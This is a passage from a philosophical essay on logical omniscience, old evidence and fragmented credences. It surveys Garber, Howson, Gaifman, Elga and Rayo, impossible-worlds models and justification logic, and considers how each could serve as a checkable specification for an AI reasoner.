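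Sprenger's own solution replaces the agent's actual credences with those of a scientist who understands the theories but does not know whether E occurred. Suppose this scientist has credence 0.4 in H, thinks it equally likely that H does and does not explain E whether or not H is true, and gives E these credences:

- 1 if H is true and explains E;
- 0.3 if H is true and does not explain E;
- 0.2 if H is false.

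Given E alone, the credence in H is 0.26 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.68. Given E and the fact that H explains it, the credence is 0.4 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.77. An explanation raises the credence in H because it makes E less surprising if H is true.

Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument but rejects these extensions to explanations that only make E probable. If doctors know that a patient has lung cancer and know how often smokers and non-smokers get it, their credence that the patient smokes already reflects those frequencies, and being told that smoking *explains* lung cancer should not change that credence. If the doctors learn the frequencies later, they have new evidence, so the problem of old evidence does not arise. Where there are no frequencies, as when two chemicals are stored together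 once and the warehouse burns down, Kinney sees no reason to grant Hartmann and Fitelson's assumptions.

The point about frequencies is persuasive when it is about doctors who have already worked out what their data imply, but less so when it is about an agent that has a million patient records and has never tabulated them. That agent could learn a great deal without collecting new records, which is the kind of learning Garber set out to describe. Kinney's argument also does not address strict entailments.

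None of these repairs provides a general rule, and Eells doubts that there is one, because the right response depends on what H and E are about and on everything else the agent believes. This seems correct. Discovering that a hypothesis in biology entails Kepler's laws should affect a scientist very differently from discovering that a theory of gravity does. Bayesians also have no general rule for when an observation supports a theory, and leave that to the initial credences.

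### Did Mercury support the theory, or did the calculation?

Howson rejects the whole approach. Garber says that in these cases the discovery of the entailment, rather than the empirical evidence, confirms the theory. Howson calls this a non sequitur. The calculation may have raised Einstein's confidence, but a drug could have done that too. Physicists, Einstein included, have always said it was Mercury's motion that confirmed general relativity. Howson also finds it bizarre that a physical theory should gain support from a statement such as "H entails E", which one can translate into a statement of pure arithmetic.

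He prefers an objective form of Bayesianism, in which a probability measures how strongly some stated information supports a claim, regardless of what anyone currently believes. One can then leave Mercury's orbit out of the information and ask how probable each theory makes it. General relativity makes it practically certain, and Newtonian theory makes it extremely improbable. If the orbit were 10,000 times more probable under general relativity, odds of 100 to 1 against that theory would become 100 to 1 in favour once the orbit was added. Howson argues that with a ratio this large, the exact starting odds hardly matter as long as they are not negligible.

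This explains better than Garber does why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence, and the charge of a non sequitur succeeds against Garber's stronger statement. But Howson's calculation uses the fact that general relativity entails the figure, so it doesn't settle what someone should believe before doing the derivation. He concedes that in his theory learning a mathematical truth cannot confirm anything, and that Bayesians need an account of uncertainty in pure mathematics, since mathematicians talk about how probable a conjecture is when very many instances support it. Garber's model at least represents an agent who has the theory and the data but hasn't yet connected them.

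Eva and Hartmann (2019) write in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* that nobody considers any existing solution definitive. They propose that a hypothesis gains support when we become more confident that it is the *only* way to account for the known evidence. Other philosophers appeal to agents whose beliefs are divided into fragments.

### The calculator as a specification

Garber's update rule is definite, which is a considerable advantage over the evolving probability model and Hacking's axioms. It is also more definite than Pettigrew's superconditioning, where several sets of weights may fit the agent's credences and give different answers. Garber's agent has credences in every combination of its sentences, so only one set of weights fits them.

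An auditor can check the rule with very little information. Before the proof, the auditor asks the system for its credences in "H entails E" and in "H, and H entails E". If the answers are 0.4 and 0.3, and the system then learns the entailment and nothing else, it must report 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, for H. The auditor must also know when the system learned the entailment, which is easy if a proof checker reports it and hard if the system reasons informally.

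A program can also meet the requirement exactly if the list of sentences is short. The list grows quickly because every pair of hypothesis and observation adds a possible entailment. Three hypotheses and three observations make fifteen atomic sentences and 32,768 truth-table rows, which a computer can handle easily. Ten of each make 120 atomic sentences and more than 10<sup>36</sup> rows. At that size the program cannot store a separate weight for each row, and the computation needed to recognise tautologies becomes an obstacle.

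The rule's main weakness is that it hardly constrains credences before a proof. A system may give credence 0.99 to the claim that the definition of π entails that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit is 7. It may also be certain that A entails B and that B entails C, but give credence 0 to "A entails C". Garber lists this among the principles that (K\*) does not guarantee. He could add it as a further constraint, but he warns that each addition brings the agent closer to omniscience. The freedom is partly welcome because it lets the student with a hundred steps of a proof on separate slips doubt that the first line entails the last. But if the student is certain of each step, (K\*) still requires them to be at least as confident of the last line as of the first.

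In Garber's theory, evidence that falls short of a proof can change an agent's credences, which it could not do under Hacking's axioms alone. If the language contains a sentence for Zhang's bound on prime gaps, the agent conditionalizes on it, and its credence in the twin prime conjecture changes by a definite amount. But the initial credences determine the direction and size of the change, and the theory allows either a rise or a fall.

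The rule also applies only to sentences already in the language. When someone proposes a new theory, Garber lets the agent add it and extend its credences to cover it, but he does not say how. A system that discovers an entailment it had never considered has no earlier credence to conditionalize with. This matters little for a calculator whose user chooses the sentences, but much more for a general-purpose AI system, which has to decide for itself which sentences a problem involves and is in that respect closer to the robot that Garber gave up on.

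The protection against Dutch books is similarly limited. As under Hacking's axioms, a bettor who has already worked out the logic can profit from an agent that has not. But if a developer uses a separate calculator for each problem, bettors who have not worked out the logic can profit too, because Garber's theory does not require two calculators to give the same credence to a sentence that appears in both. If one gives it credence 0.4 and the other 0.6, a bettor can buy a $1 bet on the sentence from the first for 40 cents, sell it to the second for 60, and keep 20 cents without knowing what the sentence means.

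## Coherence kept only locally: Gaifman, and Elga and Rayo

Haim Gaifman, and later Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, treat divisions like the one between Garber's calculators as a normal part of limited reasoning. They keep the ordinary rules of coherence but apply them only to the sentences an agent is dealing with at the time.

### Gaifman's local sets

The Gaifman condition of 1964 leads to certainty about every truth of arithmetic. In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Gaifman instead requires an agent's credences to be coherent only relative to the deductions the agent can make within a limited set of sentences.

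Suppose *n* is a particular 300-digit number, and the set contains "3 divides *n*" and "3 divides the sum of *n*'s digits". The two sentences are equivalent, but proving this takes further lines, such as "every power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3". If those lines are not in the set, the agent may give the first sentence credence 1/3 and the second 1/2. Once the set contains the whole proof, the two credences must be equal.

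Only a deduction within the set can close one of Pettigrew's rows, so the larger the set, the more logic the agent has to respect. The student whose proof is on separate slips may doubt that the first line implies the last if the set contains only those two lines, but not if it contains all hundred.

### Testing whether a number is prime

Randomised tests for prime numbers show how credences can change within a local set. In the Miller–Rabin test of whether a number *n* is prime, the tester picks a random number, called a base, and does a short calculation with it and *n*. A prime *n* passes for every base, while a composite *n* passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases.

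About one in 345 odd numbers of 300 digits is prime, so an agent that knows only that *n* is odd might start with a credence of 1/345, or odds of 1 to 344. Each round that *n* passes multiplies the odds by at least 4:

| Rounds passed | Credence that *n* is prime (at least) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.9997 |
| 20 | all but 1 in 3 billion |

Whether *n* passes with a given base is itself a truth of arithmetic. A logically omniscient agent would know the result, and whether *n* was prime, before doing the test. The local agent is uncertain about both, and it can conditionalize on each result as it would on the result of a coin toss. The figure of one quarter is reliable because the agent picks the bases at random.

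The agent's credence can also change when the set grows. Suppose the agent adds the sentences "3 divides *n*", "5 divides *n*" and "7 divides *n*", gives them credences of 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7, and treats them as independent. As it rules out each one by division, its starting credence that *n* is prime rises from 1/345 to 1/230, then 1/184, then about 1/158. If the set grows to include a complete proof that *n* is prime, only a credence of 1 is coherent, and the 0.9997 that was reasonable after ten rounds becomes a mistake. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a method that determines whether a number is prime without randomness, in time that grows only as a power of the number of digits.

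Local coherence does not require the agent to start at 1/345. After ten rounds of correct updating, an agent that started at 1/2 would be more than 99.9999% confident, and one that started at one in a trillion would still be at about one in a million.

The test protects well against a bettor who knows more than the agent. If the bettor secretly multiplies two large primes and offers the product as a prime, the chance that twenty rounds fail to expose it is less than one in a trillion. But the agent must choose its own bases. François Arnault constructed a 397-digit composite number that passes for every prime base below 307, so a system that always used the same small bases could be fooled every time. The test also doesn't help with other questions about the number, such as the last digit of its smaller prime factor.

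### Credences that shift with the question

Gaifman ends his paper by discussing what he calls the "shifting contextual character" of subjective probabilities and beliefs. On his approach, a credence depends on a set of sentences and deductions that can change from one moment to the next. An agent asked for the probability that *n* is prime may answer 1/345, but may answer differently if first asked whether 3 divides *n*, because that question prompts a calculation. Offering a bet can also change the answer, since an agent with money at stake may look for more deductions.

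This is plausible as a description of people, and it makes the betting interpretation of credence harder to apply. A bet is supposed to measure an existing credence, but offering the bet may change it. This also means that two different answers to the same question need not show that the agent has made a mistake. To tell whether it has, we have to know which sentences and deductions the agent had available each time.

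### One row for each kind of question

Elga and Rayo build this dependence on context into their formal theory. In *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019), they describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. It would be wrong to say simply that he believes or doesn't believe she lives there.

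They represent Jack with an access table. Each row pairs a type of situation, such as being asked for a name given an apartment number, with the information he can use then. In the version for decisions, each row contains a complete and coherent set of credences. Under their Fragmented Choice Rule, an agent should do whatever has the highest expected value by the credences in the row for its present situation. For an agent with only one row, this is the ordinary rule of maximizing expected value.

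Elga and Rayo treat a credence in a sentence as a credence that the sentence, as people use it, is true. A contradiction can then get a credence above 0 in some rows, even though these credences are about possible worlds. Words could have had other meanings, so there are possible worlds where "and" works differently and a string of symbols that is actually a contradiction is true.

They then require the agent to be certain, in each situation, that "and", "or" and "not" work in the normal way for the sentences it is attending to. If it is attending to "it is sunny" and "it is windy", it may not be more confident of "it is sunny and windy" than of "it is sunny". This avoids their own objection that respecting every obvious step in a chain commits an agent to the whole chain. The agent has to respect each step in some situation, but it doesn't have to respect them all in the same one.

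Their historical example is Gottlob Frege, whose system for the foundations of mathematics was inconsistent, as Bertrand Russell showed him in a 1902 letter. Frege understood his system and could follow every obvious inference in it, but he could access the information that revealed the contradiction only when attending to the case in Russell's letter. One may object that Frege was mistaken about mathematics, not about the meanings of words. Elga and Rayo agree, and reply that a belief corresponds to a pattern across the whole table, not to a high credence in one row. The objection matters less for a system that people judge by which sentences it accepts.

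### Watson thinks it over

In another of Elga and Rayo's stories, Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson cannot see this at a glance. In one of Elga and Rayo's models, his credence in it is at least 1/8 if he attends to only three sentences and these leave out some of its parts. If his credence is 0.2, buying the bet at once has an expected value of 0.2 × £100 − £5, or £15.

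Watson can also think first. If he expects thinking to settle the question, he expects a 0.2 chance of buying the bet and gaining £95, and otherwise he will decline it. Thinking first is therefore worth £19, which is £4 more than buying immediately. Under the Fragmented Choice Rule, he should think if it costs him less than £4 and buy immediately if it costs more, even though buying is certain to lose £5.

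When Watson attends to "S" and "not-W", he learns how the truth of "S and not-W" depends on theirs. He then attends to "S and not-W" together with "S", and learns that the first half of Moriarty's sentence is true exactly when S is. He also learns that the second half is true only if W is true and S is false, so the whole sentence cannot be true. After each step, he conditionalizes every row of his table on what he has just learned, and by the end every row gives Moriarty's sentence credence 0.

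Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, objects that requiring an agent to update every row is far too demanding, since Watson needs only his current row to decline the bet. Egan would prefer a graded standard, on which an agent does better the more widely a new insight spreads. A developer could apply this standard by teaching a system a result under one prompt and counting how many other prompts elicit it. A system that keeps no record between conversations would, by design, fail the requirement to update every row.

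Spreading every conclusion is not always desirable either. Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, reports Egan's earlier argument that people form perceptual beliefs automatically, and sometimes wrongly, so it can be better if an error stays in one part of the mind until they can correct it. For the same reason, a system that sometimes miscalculates might keep an unchecked result within one conversation and share it more widely after a proof checker has accepted it.

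### Omniscience within a fragment

Dividing an agent's beliefs into fragments leaves each fragment logically omniscient. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, point out that if an agent knows some premises and the relevant rules of inference within one fragment, it knows everything that follows from them in that fragment, however long the proof. Even two premises and a few rules can produce very complicated conclusions.

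If the mind is divided so finely that the premises and the rules never occur together, an agent might accept "Rome is hot" and "if Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" and still fail to conclude that there are many fountains in Rome. One could also say that the agent knows the rule in general but does not recognise this case of it. Bjerring and Tang find this hard to accept if the agent understands both premises.

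Elga and Rayo have a partial answer, since they require competence only about sentences the agent is attending to. People can attend to only a few at once. Watson's sentence contains ten smaller sentences, and if he attended to all of them together, he would have to see immediately that the whole is a contradiction. It is much less clear what a program attends to. If everything in a prompt counts, a system has to recognise every contradiction whose parts are written out in the prompt. In general, this is as hard as the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some row of a truth table makes a formula true, so a developer would need a narrower definition of attention.

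The requirement can be too strict even for short lists. Elga and Rayo credit Dogramaci with the example of a poker player who gives credence 4/52 to the next card being an ace, 13/52 to its being a heart, and 1/52 to its being both. The player must give exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart", yet few people would call a player irrational for being slightly off. A program can do the sum easily, so this strictness is a problem for the theory of human rationality rather than for a specification of an AI reasoner.

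Checking the requirement is harder than it looks. Elga and Rayo list simple conditions on any two sentences that an agent is attending to. For example, the credence in "A or B" must be the sum of the credences in A and B minus the credence in both. Suppose a system gives credence 0.5 to each of A, B and C, and 0.1 to each of "A and B", "B and C" and "A and C". With credences of 0.9 in "A or B" and the other two disjunctions, it satisfies all the conditions on pairs. But a bettor can sell it $1 bets on A, B and C for 50 cents each and buy $1 bets on the three conjunctions for 10 cents each. The bettor collects $1.20 overall and never has to pay more than $1:

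- If none of A, B and C is true, no bet pays.
- If one is true, the bettor pays $1.
- If two are true, the bettor pays $2 and receives $1.
- If all three are true, the bettor pays $3 and receives $3.

These credences do violate the underlying requirement that the connectives work normally, because no average of the eight rows for A, B and C produces them. An auditor who checks only the pairs would miss the violation. A full check is easy for ten sentences, which have 1,024 rows, but checking coherence is NP-complete even if every formula contains only two letters. Local coherence is therefore easy to check only if the sets are small or have a simple structure.

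### Old evidence in a separate fragment

Fleisher uses fragmentation to explain how Mercury's orbit could support general relativity even though Einstein already knew about the orbit. He treats evaluating a theory as a task with its own fragment, which has its own credences and background knowledge. That background knowledge includes everything relevant except the evidence being evaluated. Einstein could therefore be certain of the orbit when teaching astronomy but less than certain of it when assessing the theory.

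Suppose that in the evaluation fragment his credence in general relativity is 0.1, and his credence in the observed orbit is 1 if the theory is true and 0.05 if it is false. His overall credence in the orbit is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145, and conditionalizing on the orbit raises his credence in the theory to 0.1 ÷ 0.145, or about 0.69. A physicist today can use a similar fragment and get a similar result, which Garber's model does not allow once the physicist has learned the entailment.

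One could support almost any conclusion by choosing a convenient fragment, so Fleisher adds two constraints. The first is that the credences a fragment would have before any evidence must be the same in all of an agent's fragments or, in the version he prefers, differ by less than a set amount. In one small example, seeing 100 black ravens favours the claim that ravens are black by 8 to 1. The smallest change to the starting credences that makes the same ravens count *against* the claim by 8 to 1 totals about 0.25, so a limit below that would forbid one agent from having both sets of credences.

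The other constraint is on what the agent leaves out along with the evidence. If it sets aside R but keeps both P and "if P then R", it can still derive R, so it must drop one of them. Fleisher suggests dropping whatever has the least explanatory value, or ranking all the background knowledge by its relevance to the theory. He accepts that more than one choice may be reasonable. An auditor would need the developer to specify the choice in advance, because it can affect how strongly the evidence supports the theory.

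Fleisher argues that Garber's use of a separate language for each problem was already a kind of fragmentation, and that the special sentences about entailment are unnecessary. Physics students often hear that general relativity explains Mercury's orbit before they learn the theory in any detail, so for them the entailment is old evidence too. Their case is a good objection to Garber's account of why the orbit is evidence. But Fleisher's fragments still obey the ordinary axioms, so an agent in one of them already knows what the theory entails. He says he is not trying to solve the harder problem of logical omniscience, and his solution doesn't account for what Einstein learned by doing the calculation in 1915.

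The evaluation fragment also should not place bets, because a bettor could buy a $1 bet on Mercury's orbit from it for 14.5 cents and sell the same bet to the teaching fragment for a dollar. It seems better to treat the evaluation as a hypothetical calculation than as something Einstein believed while doing it. His view is then closer to the proposals of Howson and Sprenger than he suggests.

### A bettor who moves between contexts

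The same kind of trade works against any agent whose fragments disagree. Elga and Rayo describe a witness to a crime who always picks bearded men from line-ups but helps a police artist draw a man with no beard. Suppose the witness has credence 0.9 in "he had a beard" at the line-up and 0.2 with the artist. The witness's credences are coherent within each task if the credence in "he had no beard" is 0.1 at the line-up and 0.8 with the artist.

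At the line-up, a bettor sells the witness a $1 bet on a beard for 90 cents. In the artist's room, the bettor sells the witness a $1 bet on no beard for 80 cents. The witness has paid $1.70 and will get back $1. The bettor does not need to know anything about the crime, or any logic beyond the fact that one bet must win. Neither purchase was a mistake under the Fragmented Choice Rule, because the witness considered each price fair at the time.

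Requiring contexts to agree about the sentences they share prevents this for two contexts, provided that they agree on the credence of every combination of the shared sentences and no logical relation connects the others. It is not enough for three. Suppose one prompt concerns A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C. Under each prompt, the system gives credence 0.5 to each of the two sentences and 0.8 to their having different truth values. It is coherent under each prompt and gives each sentence the same credence in both prompts where it appears, so an auditor who compared the prompts two at a time would find nothing wrong. But at most two of the three pairs can differ, so a bettor who sells the system a $1 bet on each pair differing is sure of a profit, as in the earlier example with three credences of 0.8.

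Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that Dutch books in general work only against agents who decide on each bet separately. An agent who considered all the bets together would see that the package was certain to lose and refuse it, whatever its credences. He sees coherence as a safeguard for agents who want the convenience of deciding one thing at a time. He adds that deciding jointly is fairly easy when the offers come together but may be hard or impossible when they are spread over time, because the agent then has to commit in advance.

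Many copies of an AI system can answer different customers at once without access to what the others have agreed to, so the copies cannot easily make decisions jointly. A developer could keep a shared record of the system's open bets and check each new bet against it. This would have protected the witness, and it would also work for the three prompts if the check covered all the bets together. It would not help if the system advised different people who then acted separately.

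### Who chooses the prompt

In Gaifman's theory, a system's answer may change when a prompt supplies a new deduction or leads the system to make one. A prompt that includes the factors of *n* should certainly change the system's answer about whether *n* is prime. Elga and Rayo's theory also allows a change when the prompt only makes different information accessible, as in Jack's case. Their theory describes many memory failures well, but a developer would usually want to correct such failures instead of writing them into the requirement. Egan similarly objects to their decision rule. Someone who forgets a promise to collect the children from school and keeps working may be making the best choice given the information they have in mind, but they should have had the promise in mind.

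The choice of rows also determines whether the theory forbids anything. Elga and Rayo want the rows to be fine enough to explain as much of an agent's behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. Egan worries that one can always match information to situations to fit whatever the agent does. If every prompt had its own row, a system could give a sentence credence 0.9 under one wording of the prompt and 0.2 under another without violating any requirement.

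A bettor who writes the prompts chooses which of the system's credences to bet against, so the developer has to fix the rows beforehand. For example, the developer could put all rewordings of a question in the same row and allow a new row only when a prompt adds evidence or a calculation. An auditor could ask the same question in several ways and treat any difference in the credences as a breach. But a system would pass this audit even if it gave credence 0.99 to the remote digit of π being 7, as long as it did so for every wording.

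## Awareness, impossible worlds and reasoning counted in steps

Theories of belief that don't use numbers also imply logical omniscience. In epistemic logic, which Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, an agent either believes a sentence or does not. Logicians have spent decades trying to avoid this implication, and some of their methods also work for credences.

### Why belief reaches every consequence

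In epistemic logic, an agent believes a sentence if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent believes A, and A implies B. Then A is true in every world the agent considers possible. B is true in every possible world where A is true, so the agent also believes B, however hard it is to derive B from A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* traces many of the problems of omniscience to one axiom, in which □ means that the agent knows or believes what follows:

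□(A → B) → (□A → □B).

A single use of the axiom is a weak requirement, since we expect anyone who believes A and "if A then B" to believe B. But the axiom can be used any number of times. As Artemov and Kuznets (2009) point out in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, an omniscient agent who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White has a strategy that never loses. If it knows the product of two primes, it also knows both primes.

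### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) proposed that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In their logic of general awareness, each agent has a set of sentences it is aware of, which can vary between situations. The agent implicitly believes everything that is true in all the worlds it considers possible, but explicitly believes only those sentences that are also in its awareness set. A chess player, for example, may allow an avoidable checkmate because the opponent's move never came to mind.

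The awareness approach works well for an agent that has overlooked a sentence, but not for one that is considering a sentence and can't work out whether it is true. Suppose someone asks an agent whether the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π is 7, and suppose it is. The sentence saying so is true in every possible world, so the agent implicitly believes it. To represent the agent as undecided, we would have to say that it is unaware of the sentence it is considering.

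A more recent approach replaces the set of sentences with topics. William III of England could wonder whether England would avoid a war with France, but not whether it would avoid a nuclear war, because he had no concept of one. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) counts an agent as ignorant about a sentence if the agent does not grasp its topic, or if the sentence is true in some of the worlds the agent considers possible and false in others. The topic of a complex sentence combines the topics of its parts. A student who grasps the topics of p and q therefore cannot count as ignorant about Peirce's Law, which is built only from p and q and is true in every possible world.

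Awareness is also hard to observe. Lorini and Song (2022) compute it from the agent's belief base, a stored list of what the agent explicitly believes. An auditor with access to the list could then determine what the agent is aware of.

The awareness approach is less useful for credences. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) compared it with three others, including impossible worlds, and found that all four can represent the same states of mind in some settings but not in others, especially when probabilities are involved. The remote digit example suggests a reason. An awareness set can withhold a credence but not change it, so the credence in the true digit is either 1 or missing. To get the sensible credence of 1/10, we need worlds where the digit is different.

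### Worlds where logic fails

Hintikka himself responded to logical omniscience in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (Hintikka 1989). He added worlds that look possible to the agent but are not. An agent believes a sentence if it is true in every world, possible or impossible, that the agent has not ruled out. Veikko Rantala later developed the idea formally. Nine of Hacking's ten personal possibilities for the remote digit amount to impossible worlds, and so do some of Pettigrew's rows.

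The next question is what logic, if any, these worlds must obey. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object to both usual answers. If impossible worlds must obey some weaker logic, the agent is omniscient about that logic instead. If they need not obey any logic, an agent can believe that it is cold and wet without believing that it is cold. A natural compromise is to exclude only the obviously impossible worlds. David Lewis thought the distinction between these worlds and other impossible worlds was necessary, but said he did not understand it.

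Bjerring (2013), in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, makes the distinction precise. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if one can derive a contradiction from it in at most one step. If it takes more steps, the inconsistency is subtle. Suppose an agent considers a world where these four sentences are true:

- The office is open.
- Ann is in.
- If the office is open, then if Ann is in, the printer is on.
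- The printer is off.

In one impossible world, the office is open, Ann is in, the printer is off, and if the office is open, then the printer is on if Ann is in. It takes two steps to show that these four claims cannot all be true. Since the office is open, the printer is on if Ann is in. Since Ann is in, the printer is on, which contradicts the claim that it is off. The inconsistency is subtle, so this looks like a world that a competent but limited agent might fail to rule out.

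But on the usual conception, every sentence is either true or false in a world, including "if Ann is in, the printer is on". If that sentence is true in this world, then it and "Ann is in" imply in one step that the printer is on, which contradicts "the printer is off". If it is false, there is still a contradiction, because it follows in one step from "the office is open" and the longer conditional. Either way, the world is blatantly impossible.

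Bjerring proves that every impossible world that settles every sentence is blatantly impossible, meaning that a single step of reasoning exposes the fault. Such a world must violate the truth table for "not" or "if" somewhere, because it would be consistent if it followed both throughout, and one step is enough to expose the violation. An agent that rules out every blatantly impossible world is therefore left with only possible worlds, so it is logically omniscient. If it rules out none of them, it may be unable to draw even the simplest conclusion.

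The proof does not cover partial worlds, which leave some sentences unsettled. A partial world could contain the four sentences about the office and leave the shorter conditional unsettled. An agent that considered this world possible could believe that the office is open, and believe the longer conditional, without believing the shorter one, that the printer is on if Ann is in. To prevent this, each world would have to contain every one-step consequence of its own sentences. It would then contain everything provable from them in any number of steps.

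### Counting inferences

Skipper and Bjerring conclude that no restriction on worlds can represent limited competence. They allow impossible worlds to contain any sentences, and describe competence by what the agent can infer. The agent has a set of inference rules and can apply them up to *n* times. It cannot reason at all if *n* is 0, and can derive every logical truth if *n* is unlimited and the rules are complete.

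As in Pettigrew's theory, the agent's credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in rain but only 0.6 in "rain or snow", because a world with weight 0.1 contains "rain" but not "rain or snow". One step of reasoning adds the missing sentence to that world, which raises the credence in "rain or snow" to 0.7.

Pettigrew's rule would instead eliminate the faulty world and scale up the rest, so both credences would become 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67. Two systems could therefore start with the same credences, make the same simple inference, and then disagree about the chance of rain.

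Skipper and Bjerring have to revise several standard Bayesian principles:

| Standard principle | Revised principle |
|---|---|
| Every tautology has credence 1. | If a sentence has a proof of at most *n* steps, the agent can become certain of it by some *n*-step reasoning. |
| If A implies B, the credence in B is at least as high as the credence in A. | If B follows from A within *n* steps, some *n*-step reasoning brings the credence in B to at least the original credence in A. |
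| The credence in A given B is the credence in "A and B" divided by the credence in B. | The credence in A given B is the weight of the worlds where A is true and B is true, divided by the weight of the worlds where B is true. |

The change to conditional credence is necessary because an impossible world may contain both A and B but not "A and B". Bayes' theorem, which relates the credence in A given B to the credence in B given A, still holds.

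A more serious problem is that reasoning in this framework adds sentences to worlds but never eliminates a world. Suppose the student has credence 0.6 in Peirce's Law and 0.4 in its negation. After the student proves the law, every world contains it, so the student's credence in it is 1. But the worlds that contained its negation still do, and they keep their weight, so the credence in the negation is still 0.4. A bettor can sell the student $1 bets on both sentences for $1.40 in total and pay out only $1. A developer could fix this by eliminating any world that comes to contain both a sentence and its negation, but the result would be much closer to Pettigrew's rule.

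### From what an agent can infer to what it should infer

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that this framework describes what agents can infer, not what they should. An agent may always choose not to reason, so the framework never requires its credences to change. Skipper and Bjerring reply that they doubt a formal theory should demand particular inferences, and they repeat Harman's warning against cluttering the mind. This reply is fair for people, but a developer needs to make some inferences compulsory, since a system that never reasoned would fit the framework.

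Dogramaci makes some inferences compulsory. His rules for reasoning specify how an agent must revise its credences and on what basis. If an agent is considering a sentence and has evidence that puts it in a position to know that the sentence is true, the agent must become certain of the sentence on the basis of that evidence. A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid committed the murder, but not both, must use that knowledge to make the credences in each suspect's guilt add up to 1.

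The basis of a credence matters because two students may be certain of the same theorem, one because of a proof and the other because of a lucky guess, and only the first has reasoned well. Dogramaci argues that rules for reasoning explain the rules for credences at a moment, and not the other way round. Someone who reasons properly will end up with suitable credences, but someone can also reach them by a bizarre route.

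This seems right, and it matters for AI because a system that reaches a correct answer by bad reasoning may get the next one wrong. But it makes the requirement harder to check, because an auditor can read the argument a system wrote without knowing whether the system's answer depended on it.

The rules are also incomplete. Dogramaci says that it is hard to find rules forbidding an agent from adopting a credence. Forbidding certainty without knowledge, for example, would be too strict. If God is about to pick a real number at random, it can be rational to be certain that the number will not be 42, even though nobody knows this. His rules therefore cover much of how to respond to a proof, but little of what to believe without one.

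### What counts as a step

Skipper and Bjerring deliberately leave the choice of inference rules open, but a developer would have to choose. Peirce's Law has a one-step proof if filling in a truth table counts as one step, but a four-step proof if each row counts as a step. Bjerring had to make a similar choice. Under the usual rules, getting both A and not-A from "A and not-A" takes two steps, so even this plain contradiction would have counted as subtle. He therefore adopted a rule that gives both in one step.

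Even with fixed rules, there is more than one way to count steps. Skipper and Bjerring say that if an agent can reach A within *n* steps and B within *n* steps, it can reach "A and B" within *n* + 1. This is true if steps taken in parallel count as one. But an agent that starts with "C and A" and "D and B" can reach A in one step and B in one step, yet it must apply the rules three times, rather than two, to reach "A and B".

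A short derivation may also be hard to find. If a system could apply ten rules at each of twenty steps, there would be 10<sup>20</sup> sequences to try. We can therefore infer little from a limit of twenty steps about how much computation the system needs or what it will work out.

A system may also reach an answer without deriving it. In *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, Soysal (2023) holds that an agent already knows whatever it can easily and correctly compute. Soysal's example is Ola, who has never thought about the number 19,822 but immediately gives the right answer when asked to add 2 to it. On this view, she knew the answer before anyone asked. She may also know that her school has 6,299 students without knowing whether that number is prime, because she has no quick way to check.

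This suits an AI system better than a step count does, because a tester can set timed questions without knowing whether the system calculates the answers or has stored them. But requiring a system to be correct whenever it answers is not enough because, as Soysal notes, on earlier models of this kind an algorithm can count as sound even if it never answers yes. A developer would also have to list the questions the system must be able to answer and the time allowed for each. As an account of knowledge, the model also does not specify what credence Ola should have that 6,299 is prime.

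### Claims that come with a proof

*Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2014) keeps the idea that a rational agent can draw conclusions, but makes the size of a knowledge claim reflect the work behind it. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem did not help anyone know that it was true. By contrast, the Four Colour Theorem (that four colours are enough for any map) has a proof that the proof-checking program Coq can verify, though most people could not follow it in full.

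They propose two tests for a logic of knowledge. A logic passes the weak test if, whenever it implies that the agent knows F, F has a proof no longer than some fixed power of the length of the claim "the agent knows F". It passes the strong test if an algorithm can also construct such a proof from the claim, in time bounded by some fixed power of the claim's length.

Ordinary epistemic logic almost certainly fails both tests. In its notation, "the agent knows F" is □F, only one symbol longer than F. So if the logic passed the weak test, every tautology would have a fairly short proof. If it passed the strong test, there would be a fast method for finding these proofs, and hence for solving every NP-complete problem. Few computer scientists expect either to be true.

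Artemov and Kuznets then add information to the claim in stages. They first add the number of steps, so the claim becomes "the agent can know F in *n* steps". This passes the weak test if proof length is measured in lines, but only if writing *n* takes up as much space as *n* separate marks. In ordinary notation, claiming a proof of a million steps would take only a seven-digit number. The step count also doesn't help in finding the proof.

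To pass the strong test, the claim must also show how the steps fit together and which axioms they use. Justification logic, which Artemov began to develop in the 1990s, does this by replacing "the agent knows F" with "*t* is a justification for F", where the formula *t* records the structure of the proof. If *s* justifies "if A then B" and *t* justifies A, then *s*·*t* justifies B. In the office example, let *a* justify "the office is open", *b* justify "Ann is in" and *r* justify the longer conditional. Then *r*·*a* justifies "if Ann is in, the printer is on", and (*r*·*a*)·*b* justifies "the printer is on".

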